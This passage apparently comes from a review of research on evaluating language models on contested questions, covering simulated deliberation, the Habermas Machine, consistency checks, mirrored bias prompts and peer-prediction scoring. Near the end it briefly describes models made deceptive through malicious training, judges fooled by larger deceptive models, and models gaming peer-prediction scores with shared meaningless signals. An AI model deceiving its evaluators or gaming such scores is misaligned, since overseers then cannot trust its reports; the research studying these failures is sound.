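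DelibSim compares groups that talked with groups that only repeated the survey. An agent that talks also spends more time reasoning about the topic, so its answers might change because of that reasoning and not because of the other agents. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects. They gave six models the profiles of invented Korean citizens and put the resulting agents in groups of six, with three on each side of a policy question. After three rounds of debate, 35 to 50% of the agents had changed sides.

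They then ran the same agents as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. For five of the six models, the groups ended with almost the same average split as in the debates. With the main model, GPT-6-sol, the other participants changed the result by about one agent in every three groups, beyond the variation between repeated runs. Most of this change came from the one question that divided the agents before they talked.

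The agents seemed to drift towards the answer their model favoured, regardless of who else took part in the discussion. A single line restating an agent's starting position largely stopped the drift. Jang and colleagues also gave agents an argument against their current view and varied its supposed source. Between 81 and 93% of agents changed sides when the prompt presented the argument as their own previous statement. In every model, fewer changed sides when the prompt attributed the argument to another participant than when it gave no source.

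These results make discourse scores look even less informative. Groups where no agent changed sides scored at least as well on justification, respect and responding to others as groups where many agents did.

Jang and colleagues also tried to reproduce a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from the records of real respondents, giving each agent an age, sex, province, occupation and party.

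| Share in favour of resuming, among those who took a side | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After the discussion | 59.2% | Below 50% in every model |

The panel's share barely moved during its three-day session, from 59.3% to 59.2%, while the models' shares moved by up to 18 percentage points. All six models could correctly report that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, but their agents still ended with a majority against it. The agents had far less information and guidance than the panel, which heard from experts and had moderators. But the failure began before the agents had read or discussed anything, so a more realistic discussion wouldn't fully fix it.

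### A card puzzle with a right answer

None of these experiments can show whether the models' views got better, because their questions have no answer key. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used a puzzle with a known correct answer, the Wason selection task. People see four cards, such as A, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

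Shao used agents to replay 100 online group discussions of the puzzle. Each agent started with the answer that one real participant had given before the discussion. The agents all ran on the same DeepSeek model, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

| | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11% | 13% |
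| Chat mode | 54% | 32% |
| Reasoning mode | 84% | 12% |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% |

The models agreed far more often than the people did. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers counted agreement. About a fifth of the people never posted, and one silent member with an old answer is enough to break a consensus. But the models still agreed too often in a fairer comparison, limited to the 45 groups where everyone spoke. In those, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the model groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode.

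The reworded puzzle replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic. Reasoning-mode groups still agreed almost every time, but about three quarters of them were now unanimously wrong. The new wording was less natural, which may explain some of the extra mistakes. Either way, the agents' agreement was almost no evidence of whether they were right.

Shao also ran the original puzzle with the agents' messages hidden from one another. In chat mode, 26% of groups agreed on the right answer and 5% on a wrong one when messages were hidden, compared with 55% and 32% when they were visible. Discussion produced many more correct groups but made agreement a less reliable sign of correctness, because the share of unanimous groups that were right fell from 85% to 63%. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed on the right answer with messages hidden, and slightly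 fewer did so after discussion.

Chat-mode agents in the puzzle clearly responded to one another, whereas hiding the other agents made little difference to the sealed monologues in the Korean study. The puzzle's demonstrable answer may explain this difference, since an agent that sees why the 7 matters has a reason to switch that it can pass on. Shao also used agents to replay five classroom groups, with 20 people in all, who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents converged less than the people did and held on to their starting opinions. Five groups are too few to support a general claim, but the result is a reason not to assume that models always agree too much.

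### Discussions that improved accuracy

A more encouraging result comes from Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They formed groups of three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged short messages, about seven words long, for up to ten rounds and tried to reach a consensus. Three of their studies bear on the question here:

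- The models estimated how many small disks were in a jar, from 14 photographs.
- They rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The reviewers had chosen half of these for oral presentation and rejected the rest.
- They forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup before the matches took place.

In all three studies, the group's consensus was moderately more accurate than the average of its members' first answers. In the jar study, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. In the football study, four consensus forecasts together beat the average of 12 separate forecasts on 31 of the 44 events. They also did about as well as betting-market odds, even though the models had no news from the year before the tournament.

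Extra thinking time doesn't explain the gains. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested groups of three copies of one model on the jars and some of the papers. The copies talked just as much but did no better than the average of their separate answers. On the jars, models also improved when they saw the other models' numbers without talking, but less than they did through discussion.

However, the best single model beat the mixed group in each of these studies. Gemini was best at estimating disks and forecasting matches, and Claude was best at rating papers. Someone with past results for a task could use them to pick the right model. Discussion is more useful when nobody knows which model to trust, and ill-structured questions have no answer key to check the models against.

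### Why the results differ

Shao's study and that of Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Shao tested whether groups of models agree as often as groups of people, while Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told their models to seek agreement and tested whether discussion brought the answer closer to the truth. The same groups could produce both results. Shao's chat-mode agents reached the right answer together twice as often when they could talk, which would count as a success in the other study.

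Mixing model families clearly mattered for the jars and the papers, but this may be because the models started with different answers, and mixing families is only one way to get those. Shao's agents were all copies of one model and still gained from talking in chat mode, perhaps because each began with a different person's answer. Mixing families did not bring diversity near the human level in DelibSim.

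Whether the answer can be checked probably matters too. If three models disagree about the number of disks, at least two are wrong, and the one with the best estimate can point to the coin beside the jar that shows the scale. There may be no mistake to find if they disagree about whether safety outweighs access on the main street. The conference papers fall in between, since the target was the human reviewers' verdict, which is open to dispute.

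None of the experiments varied only the target. A better test would ask the same mixed groups to forecast the takings of the street's shops and to say whether the town should close the street. Researchers could score the forecasts against the sales figures and use the DRI for the second question, with sealed monologues as a control for both.

### Moral disputes and the order of speaking

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, took 1,000 everyday moral disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the posts that had divided commenters most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated in pairs who was to blame, for up to four rounds.

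When both models in a debate answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3% of its debates with Claude and fewer than 1% of those with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28 to 41%. When the models took turns, however, GPT-4.1 was the most likely to follow the answer another model had just given. It agreed with Claude in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 did.

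The two results are consistent if GPT-4.1 sticks to what it has already said. An agent that speaks second has not yet given a verdict, so it can adopt the first speaker's without contradicting itself. This explanation resembles the Korean finding that agents give most weight to their own earlier statements, though the experiments used different models.

Speaking order could also change the group's verdict. When all three models took turns, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, they cleared the poster of blame in over 70% of the disputes. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A group's moral judgement measured with a single speaking order therefore depends partly on that order. Averaging over all the orders would reduce the problem.

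Sachdeva and van Nuenen then told the models to give more weight to consensus. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict five times as often against Claude and 18 times as often against Gemini, but the share of debates ending in agreement rose by only 3 and 10 percentage points, respectively. Sometimes both models switched to the other's verdict at the same time, so they still disagreed.

Another model also listed the values behind each explanation. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the two sides' values became 30 to 60% more similar. A model that has adopted a new verdict may simply write reasons to suit it, so this doesn't establish that the two sides reached a shared understanding. The models are old now, and each debate ran only once, so the exact rates matter less than how strongly they depended on the format.

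### People talking to chatbots

Hewitt and colleagues used DeliberationBench, which takes past deliberative polls as its standard, to study changes in people's views. They recruited 4,088 Americans, asked for their views on some of 65 policy proposals, and assigned each person one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed the proposals with the chatbot, while the rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone then gave their views again.

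For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change of opinion with the change in the earlier poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This association was significant for both ordinary political questions (p = 0.02) and questions about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01), but for neither set in the control group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

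Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issue caused the shifts. They are probably right, but the control group is weaker evidence than it seems. It had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. Testing directly whether the two associations differ would be more convincing than comparing two separate p-values.

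People's answers became more varied after the conversations. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, whereas the polls had reduced it by 0.13. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed in the polls but did not change significantly after the conversations.

After discussion, the average ratings of two groups can move in the same direction while ratings converge in one group and spread out in the other. Suppose half the participants in a group rate a proposal 8 and half rate it 2. If the supporters move to 9 and the opponents to 1.5, the average rises from 5 to 5.25, as it might in a deliberative poll, but the gap between the two sides widens from 6 points to 7.5.

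The chatbots may not have caused the wider spread. The rise was significant by itself (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). Some of the rise may come from asking people the same questions twice. There is better evidence that a short chat does not bring people's views closer together the way a deliberative poll does.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, although they did not confirm this. The set-up may also have encouraged it, because the suggested opening message, which people could edit, asked the chatbot to help the user "explore my own views". Nobody in the conversation was likely to disagree sincerely, whereas a deliberative poll brings together people with different views. The conversations also averaged only ten minutes. To find out which of these factors matters, researchers could give people a chatbot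 that argues the other side, or let two people with opposing views talk to it together.

This benchmark does not yet distinguish between models. The six models had similar effects on people's opinions, even though participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others. This suggests that user ratings are a poor guide to how a chatbot changes people's minds.

### The Habermas Machine

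A model can also act as a go-between for a group of people. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher whose work also inspired the Discourse Quality Index. Google DeepMind researchers and their colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

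1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the winners, as if the members had held an election.
5. The members rank the top drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
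6. The machine uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the members vote again.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, a clear but modest preference, since 50% would mean no difference. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first ones. The machine's first statements gave minority views proportionate weight, and the statements revised after criticism gave them more than proportionate weight.

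Flechtner objects that approval doesn't show that people reasoned together. The members never talk to one another directly, and the machine may just have found a wording that nobody minds. If its statement were "the main street should be safe for children and good for business", the shopkeeper and the parent would both approve, but they could still want exactly what they wanted before. The machine's method makes this a real risk, because it picks the statement it predicts people will rank highly.

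Flechtner also argues that models struggle to produce coherent rankings of their own, which casts doubt on a system that depends on predicting people's rankings. This point seems weaker, because the researchers trained the second model on participants' real rankings and the members themselves still vote on the statements. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed more to the high approval than any other part of the system.

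The evidence in the machine's favour goes beyond approval. Groups were less divided after using it, while simply sharing opinions left groups as divided as before, so something in the process did change people's minds. People may have been persuaded by other members' reasons, which the statement passed on in a form they could accept. Or they may have been conforming to a fluent statement presented as the group's view.

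Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes an argument by the philosopher Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organized to produce consensus. On that view, a group that rejects every joint statement may still have deliberated well.

Flechtner proposes giving the members a DRI survey before and after the discussion. As a control, researchers could also show some groups a statement that the machine had written for different people discussing the same question. If these groups' views changed just as much, the members' own opinions and criticisms could not have caused the change. Researchers could also ask everyone who approved a statement about the street to rank the five plans for the street. If the shopkeeper's and the parent's rankings were no closer than before, the statement had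 only hidden their disagreement.

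## Tests that need no human standard

When people supply the standard, a critic can always say that the benchmark's builders asked the wrong people. Some tests avoid this objection by comparing a model's answers only with one another, or with answers that other people or models gave independently. These tests can find faults in what a model writes about closing the town's main street without anyone first deciding whether the town should close it.

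### Catching contradictions

Suppose a model gives a 0.4 chance that sales at the street's shops will rise next year. Asked separately, it gives a 0.5 chance that sales will rise and the buses will run on time. At least one of these estimates is wrong, because both events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A grader can detect the error without waiting for the sales figures, but can't tell from the contradiction alone which estimate is wrong.

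Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. They then ask the model each question separately and check whether its answers break that relation.

Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where programs are far better than people. If a board has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or mirroring it does not change who is winning. They gave 200,000 such positions to Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions. A search designed to find inconsistent positions found up to nine times more failures than random sampling, so a model that passes a random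 set of checks may still have serious faults.

They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts. The table gives the share of question sets with a strong violation, meaning one above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
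| Some quantities, such as sports records, can only move one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. Both models are old, and simple checks have since become too easy. *LogiConBench* (2026) reports that the best models already score above 95% on earlier tests of logical consistency, so it generates longer and harder combinations of rules. The last row of the table had already suggested that more complicated relations would stay difficult for longer.

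The same method works for decisions that people dispute. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with changed criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. People who disagree about who should get bail can still agree that the model made a mistake in these cases.

### Turning inconsistency into a price

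Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure how serious a contradiction is by treating probabilities as prices for bets. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader could sell it a bet on each for 60 cents. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, whoever won. The inconsistency score is the largest profit a trader could guarantee under the rules of a particular kind of betting market. For a model that gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the score is

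−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Two probabilities that should add up to 1 score 0.01 if they are 0.5 and 0.6, and Paleka and colleagues use that score as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because errors near certainty cost more in this kind of market.

The researchers used ten relations to test forecasters on questions with known outcomes, and found that inconsistent models usually made worse forecasts. Across all ten relations, the inconsistency score correlated with forecasting error at 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from news articles. Errors on a general knowledge test correlated with forecasting error at 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency seems to be at least as good a guide to forecasting accuracy.

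Some relations tracked forecasting error much more closely than others. One requires the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, to equal the chance of both. Violations of it correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 and 0.71. For the requirement that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent models tended to forecast worse. Paleka and colleagues tested a limited set of forecasters and warn that better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

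Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the trader's guaranteed profit on one or two relations made them more consistent on those relations, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other relations. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the first relation in the table fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

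### ACCoRD

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), part of Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies consistency checks to questions that, unlike most forecasts, later events won't resolve. For each item, separate runs of a model give probabilities or an order of preference, and a constraint specifies which combinations of answers are consistent.

In an invented probability item, a model might be asked how likely it is that the town has a duty to close the street, and how likely it is that closing it would be morally permissible. The first number can't be higher than the second, because nobody has a duty to do something wrong. In a preference item, a model that ranks a pedestrian street above a bus lane, and a bus lane above no change, should also rank the pedestrian street above no change.

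Models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated process filtered out bad ones. The researchers then checked and approved 567, about 4%, and only these count towards the index. The human check matters because a faulty constraint penalizes good answers. For example, a constraint that makes the best plan the town's duty would penalize anyone who thinks a town may choose a plan that is merely good enough. People still have to agree on how the answers should fit together, but that is usually much easier than agreeing on the answers.

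A score of 0 means the model does no better than random guessing, and 100 means perfect consistency. The scores don't use human ratings, so noise in such ratings can't explain why even the best models fall well short of 100. Cooper and colleagues are very uncertain about when models will reach the top of the scale. Refusals can make scores harder to compare. For example, GPT-4 declined to answer 18% of the items in full.

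### Consistent and absurd

A model can pass every consistency check and still be useless. For example, a model could be certain that closing the street will triple every shop's sales, and give a probability of 1 to every statement that is true in that imaginary future and 0 to every statement that is false in it. Its answers would satisfy all ten of the relations that Paleka and colleagues use, because the rules of probability apply to imaginary futures too. The model could also rank the plans for the street alphabetically, and a check on its preferences would never find a cycle.

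A model can also satisfy seven of the ten relations by answering 50% to every question. Such a model fails the two relations that multiply conditional probabilities and the one that splits "P or Q" into P and "Q without P". Its failure on the first two may help to explain why they best predicted accuracy when Paleka and colleagues used the betting score.

In *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, Oesterheld, one of the developers of LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated arguments, tested whether consistency indicates philosophical skill. Models reworded 398 critiques from the dataset, and Oesterheld approved each new version by hand. For 32 models, the experiment then compared how much their ratings changed when only the wording did with how much their ranking of critiques differed from the expert's. A model that gave every critique the same rating would look perfectly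 consistent, so the consistency measure divides the change in a model's ratings by how much its ratings vary overall.

The correlation between inconsistency and error was 0.19, or 0.38 after Oesterheld removed one extremely inconsistent model. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. Oesterheld also ran GPT-5 Nano with 116 random combinations of prompt and temperature to see whether settings that made it more consistent also made it a better judge. The correlation was 0.24. The same experiment with Claude Haiku 3 gave 0.03, which could easily be chance. Passing a consistency check is therefore only weak evidence of good judgement, although failing one is strong evidence of a fault.

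It is also not settled how consistent a model's moral views should be. In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (2026), Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six kinds of moral consistency and argue that breaking each is sometimes justified. They would let a model be inconsistent if it has a recognizable reason and makes that reason clear. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) raises the deeper problem that truths about values may not form a system. If they don't, models can't infer some of them from others the way they can with facts.

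A council might put safety first on one street and access first on the next without following a formula. This is a good objection to tests that require a model to treat similar cases alike, because people can disagree about which cases are similar. It is a weaker objection to tests of whether a model's probabilities are consistent. Under any theory of values, it is a mistake to give a 0.4 chance that closing a street is wrong and a 0.5 chance that closing it is both wrong and unpopular.

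### Mirrored prompts

Another test compares how a model treats people on opposite sides of a dispute. For example, a shopkeeper might ask for a letter against closing a street to traffic, and a parent might ask for a letter in favour of it. If the parent gets three detailed paragraphs and the shopkeeper gets a short list followed by a warning about road deaths, the model is favouring the parent, whichever of them is right.

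Anthropic has reported assessments of political bias for each of its models since February 2025, and it published its "Paired Prompts" method in November 2025. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic* (2025), the model has to argue in one reply that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and in another that it weakens healthcare. A model judge decides whether the two replies are equally detailed and engaged. The tests also measure whether the replies acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often the model refuses.

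The article *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 95% of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the judge and one of the models being tested, Anthropic also used GPT-5 as a judge on 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The rating of such a pair depends on whether even-handedness means a similar tone or equally useful help, so two careful judges can give the same model quite different scores.

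OpenAI had described its own test a month earlier, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It covers about 100 topics with roughly 500 prompts. Each topic comes in five versions, which run from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, a model judge looks for five faults:

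- dismissing the user's view
- escalating the user's emotional language
- expressing political opinions of its own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than the earlier models GPT-4o and o3. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that strongly liberal prompts triggered more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the gap was smaller for GPT-5. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies show signs of political bias. That estimate covers all uses of ChatGPT, including recipes and code, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles political questions.

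Anthropic's even-handedness scores have since risen. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports a score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. The site could not find how many prompts or which judge was used to produce that score. It tested two Claude models on 36 prompt pairs of its own, and a judge from another company rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This fits a very high score but can't confirm 99%, because a model that is even-handed only 90% of the time would still have a small chance of passing all 36.

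Anthropic also trains Claude for what the test measures. In a 2026 post on election safeguards, it says it rewards the model for treating political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. A score of 99% may partly reflect how well that training fits this kind of prompt. Prompt pairs written naturally by people who don't know the test would be a better check on whether Claude also treats viewpoints equally in response to other kinds of prompt.

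### Whether equal treatment is the right standard

Mirrored prompts don't need a correct answer, but they do need a standard of fairness, and people disagree about that too. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic conceded there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

The best argument for equal treatment is that both sides could accept it without settling their dispute. The shopkeeper and the parent are both entitled to put their case to the council, and a letter-writing tool that works better for one gives that person an unfair advantage. This argument is convincing when their disagreement comes from caring about different things.

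A test of even-handedness is weaker when the disagreement is about facts. Suppose a shopkeeper wants a leaflet saying that a road closure would increase road injuries, a parent wants one saying that it would reduce them, and good evidence supports the parent. Two equally confident leaflets would mislead readers, but a model that adds a warning only to the shopkeeper's leaflet will lose points for even-handedness. The test could allow for this by judging warnings according to the evidence, but someone would then have to judge the evidence.

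OpenAI's test faces a related criticism. The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* argues that the test is aimed mainly at stopping ChatGPT from agreeing with users and has little to do with finding the truth. Avoiding flattery is still worthwhile, because a model that reflects each user's politics will give opposite accounts of the same facts to users who disagree.

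The results also depend on which pairs are chosen. OpenAI took its topics partly from US party platforms, so a model could do well on them and still treat people unfairly in a country with different parties. A test built around two sides, such as the shopkeeper and the parent, may also leave out a resident who agrees with neither and wants the street open only to buses.

Even-handedness can also conflict with consistency. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether a model expresses consistent beliefs in debates where people's values differ. If a model writes a persuasive letter for each side, testers who read both letters as its own beliefs will conclude that it contradicts itself. But a model can help both sides well and still give a consistent estimate of what the closure would do to trade. Testers can check for this by requesting the letters, then asking for the estimate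 in neutral words in a fresh conversation.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction covers scoring rules that reward an answer for the information it gives about other people's or models' answers. It comes from economics, where researchers wanted to pay people for honest answers that nobody could check. One of the best-known versions is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004. Everyone answers a question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. An answer then scores

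ln(share who chose it ÷ share that people predicted)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, a kind of average that very low predictions pull down sharply. People also earn points for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully. The table applies the formula to the residents' answers, with invented predictions.

| Answer | Chosen by | Predicted | Score |
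|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 35% | 45% | −0.25 |
| Support | 25% | 15% | 0.51 |
| Neutral | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Oppose | 20% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Strongly oppose | 10% | 15% | −0.41 |

"Strongly support" is the most popular answer and gets full credit under panel scoring, but here it loses points because people expected it to be even more popular. "Support" scores highest because it was more common than people predicted.

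This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. Suppose the residents know that either 70% or 30% of them support the closure, and at first think the two equally likely. A supporter then raises the probability that supporters are the majority from 50% to 70%, and so expects the level of support to be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%, or 58%. An opponent reasons the same way and expects 42%.

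A supporter therefore expects support to be higher than the average prediction, which the opponents' lower predictions pull down. If everyone else is honest, the supporter expects to score about 0.07 for answering "support" and −0.22 for pretending to oppose the closure. By the same reasoning, opponents do better if they answer "oppose", even if they believe they are in the minority, whereas rewarding agreement with the majority would give them a reason to lie.

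The calculation assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and learns from their own view in the same way. The score gives people a reason to say what they think, but it can't show that they are right.

### What one review says about another

Essays and reviews rarely match word for word, so nobody can count how many people gave the same answer. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to estimate how much one text reveals about another. This measure is called GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information). GEM scores a review of a scientific paper by comparing it with a second review of the same paper, and the second review doesn't have to be especially good.

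1. A language model rewrites both reviews in a standard style, so that tone and phrasing count for less.
2. Another model calculates how probable the text of the second review is, one token at a time.
3. It repeats the calculation with the first review in its prompt.
4. The score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

If the first review points out that the control group was too small, and this makes the second review four times as probable, the score is ln 4, or 1.39. "This is an interesting paper" would probably score close to 0, because it could be about anything. But a review can also score well just by repeating the paper's topic. A second version, GEM-S, includes the paper's abstract in both calculations, so the score reflects only what the review adds to the abstract.

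Xu and colleagues tested both versions on human reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They damaged the reviews in three ways, then made two changes that added nothing of value. The table shows how far the average score moved, in standard deviations, compared with the scores from GPT-4o as a judge.

| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
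| Delete every other sentence | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Delete them and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Replace it with a review based only on the abstract | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |
| Reword it with GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Add meaningless sentences | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

GPT-4o was better at detecting missing sentences, but it scored a review that a model had made up from the abstract alone higher than one by someone with access to the whole paper. Padding and rewording also raised the scores it gave. GEM and GEM-S lowered the score for all three kinds of damage and did not significantly raise it for padding or rewording.

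GPT-4o did slightly better on reviews that nobody had tampered with. Xu and colleagues compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews. The rank correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM. GEM's advantage is therefore that its scores are harder to manipulate, which matters most when someone has a reason to do so.

The choice of background information can also change whether models or humans score higher. Several large models scored higher than the average human reviewer on GEM, with or without the abstract in the calculation. When the calculation also included the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues suggest that models are good at finding and repeating what authors admit, while people tend to leave it out.

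### Peer prediction among models

GEM still needs human reviews, but *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses only models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the "expert", predicts one model's answer before and after seeing another's. If seeing that other answer improves the prediction, the model that wrote it gets credit. Every model takes a turn as the one whose answer is predicted and as the one whose answer is shown, and the scores are summed over all the pairs.

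In peer prediction, the expert doesn't need the right answer and can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. Qiu and colleagues report that a model judge did worse than random guessing when it rated deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction resisted deception better as the size gap between the expert and the models grew, including when the models were over 100 times larger.

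They also used the scores to train a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) that earlier malicious training had made less truthful. They scored its possible answers by peer prediction, using an expert of only 0.135 billion parameters, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness.

These are impressive results for such a small expert. But the researchers could measure the recovery only because they had correct answers to compare with. On a question like the street closure, they couldn't check in this way whether training had made the model more truthful or just more predictable.

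In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use a simpler question that works with any chatbot. They show a model two texts and ask whether both come from the same source, such as two summaries of the same document. If the model correctly identifies 80% of the pairs that share a source and 90% of the pairs that don't, its score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1, or 0.7. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.

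They justify this method by arguing that a writer who distorts a summary can only lose information about the document. They tested it against deliberate attempts to fool the evaluator, measuring how often it ranked a pair of faithful texts above a pair with one bad text. Guessing would score 0.50. Their method stayed between 0.70 and 0.77, while model judges that rated quality directly fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

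### When the respondents share their mistakes

All these methods assume that answers are related only because of their subject matter. Xu and colleagues state this as the condition that two reviews are independent given the paper. If two reviewers both mention a small control group, the most likely explanation should be that the control group is small.

Suppose eight of ten models have learned from the same web article that trade in the next town rose after it closed its main street, and the article doesn't mention the new car park. Their answers about the town's own plan will predict one another very well, so all eight will score highly. All eight are honestly reporting what they learned, and the theory behind peer prediction guarantees only that honest and informative answers will do well. It doesn't rule out an error that honest answers share.

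Qiu and colleagues' partial reply is that a better-informed model can help the expert predict a worse-informed one. Someone who knows about the car park may also know that most people have overlooked it. This works if the expert can infer the common mistake from the better answer, but it is much less likely to work if that answer never mentions the mistake.

Models could also coordinate on something irrelevant. If every model began its answer with a word determined by the fifth letter of the question, the answers would be easier to match with one another but no more useful. Robertson and Koyejo concede that their guarantee, which covers a model that distorts what it knows, can fail when several models add the same useless signal. Training on peer prediction scores could produce such signals unintentionally, because a shared habit raises every model's score.

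Models trained on similar data don't meet the assumption by default, because they learn from many of the same web pages and some learn from one another's output. The 32 models that Li and colleagues tested shared many errors. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reference review came from GPT-4o, their measure might unfairly rank GPT-4o first.

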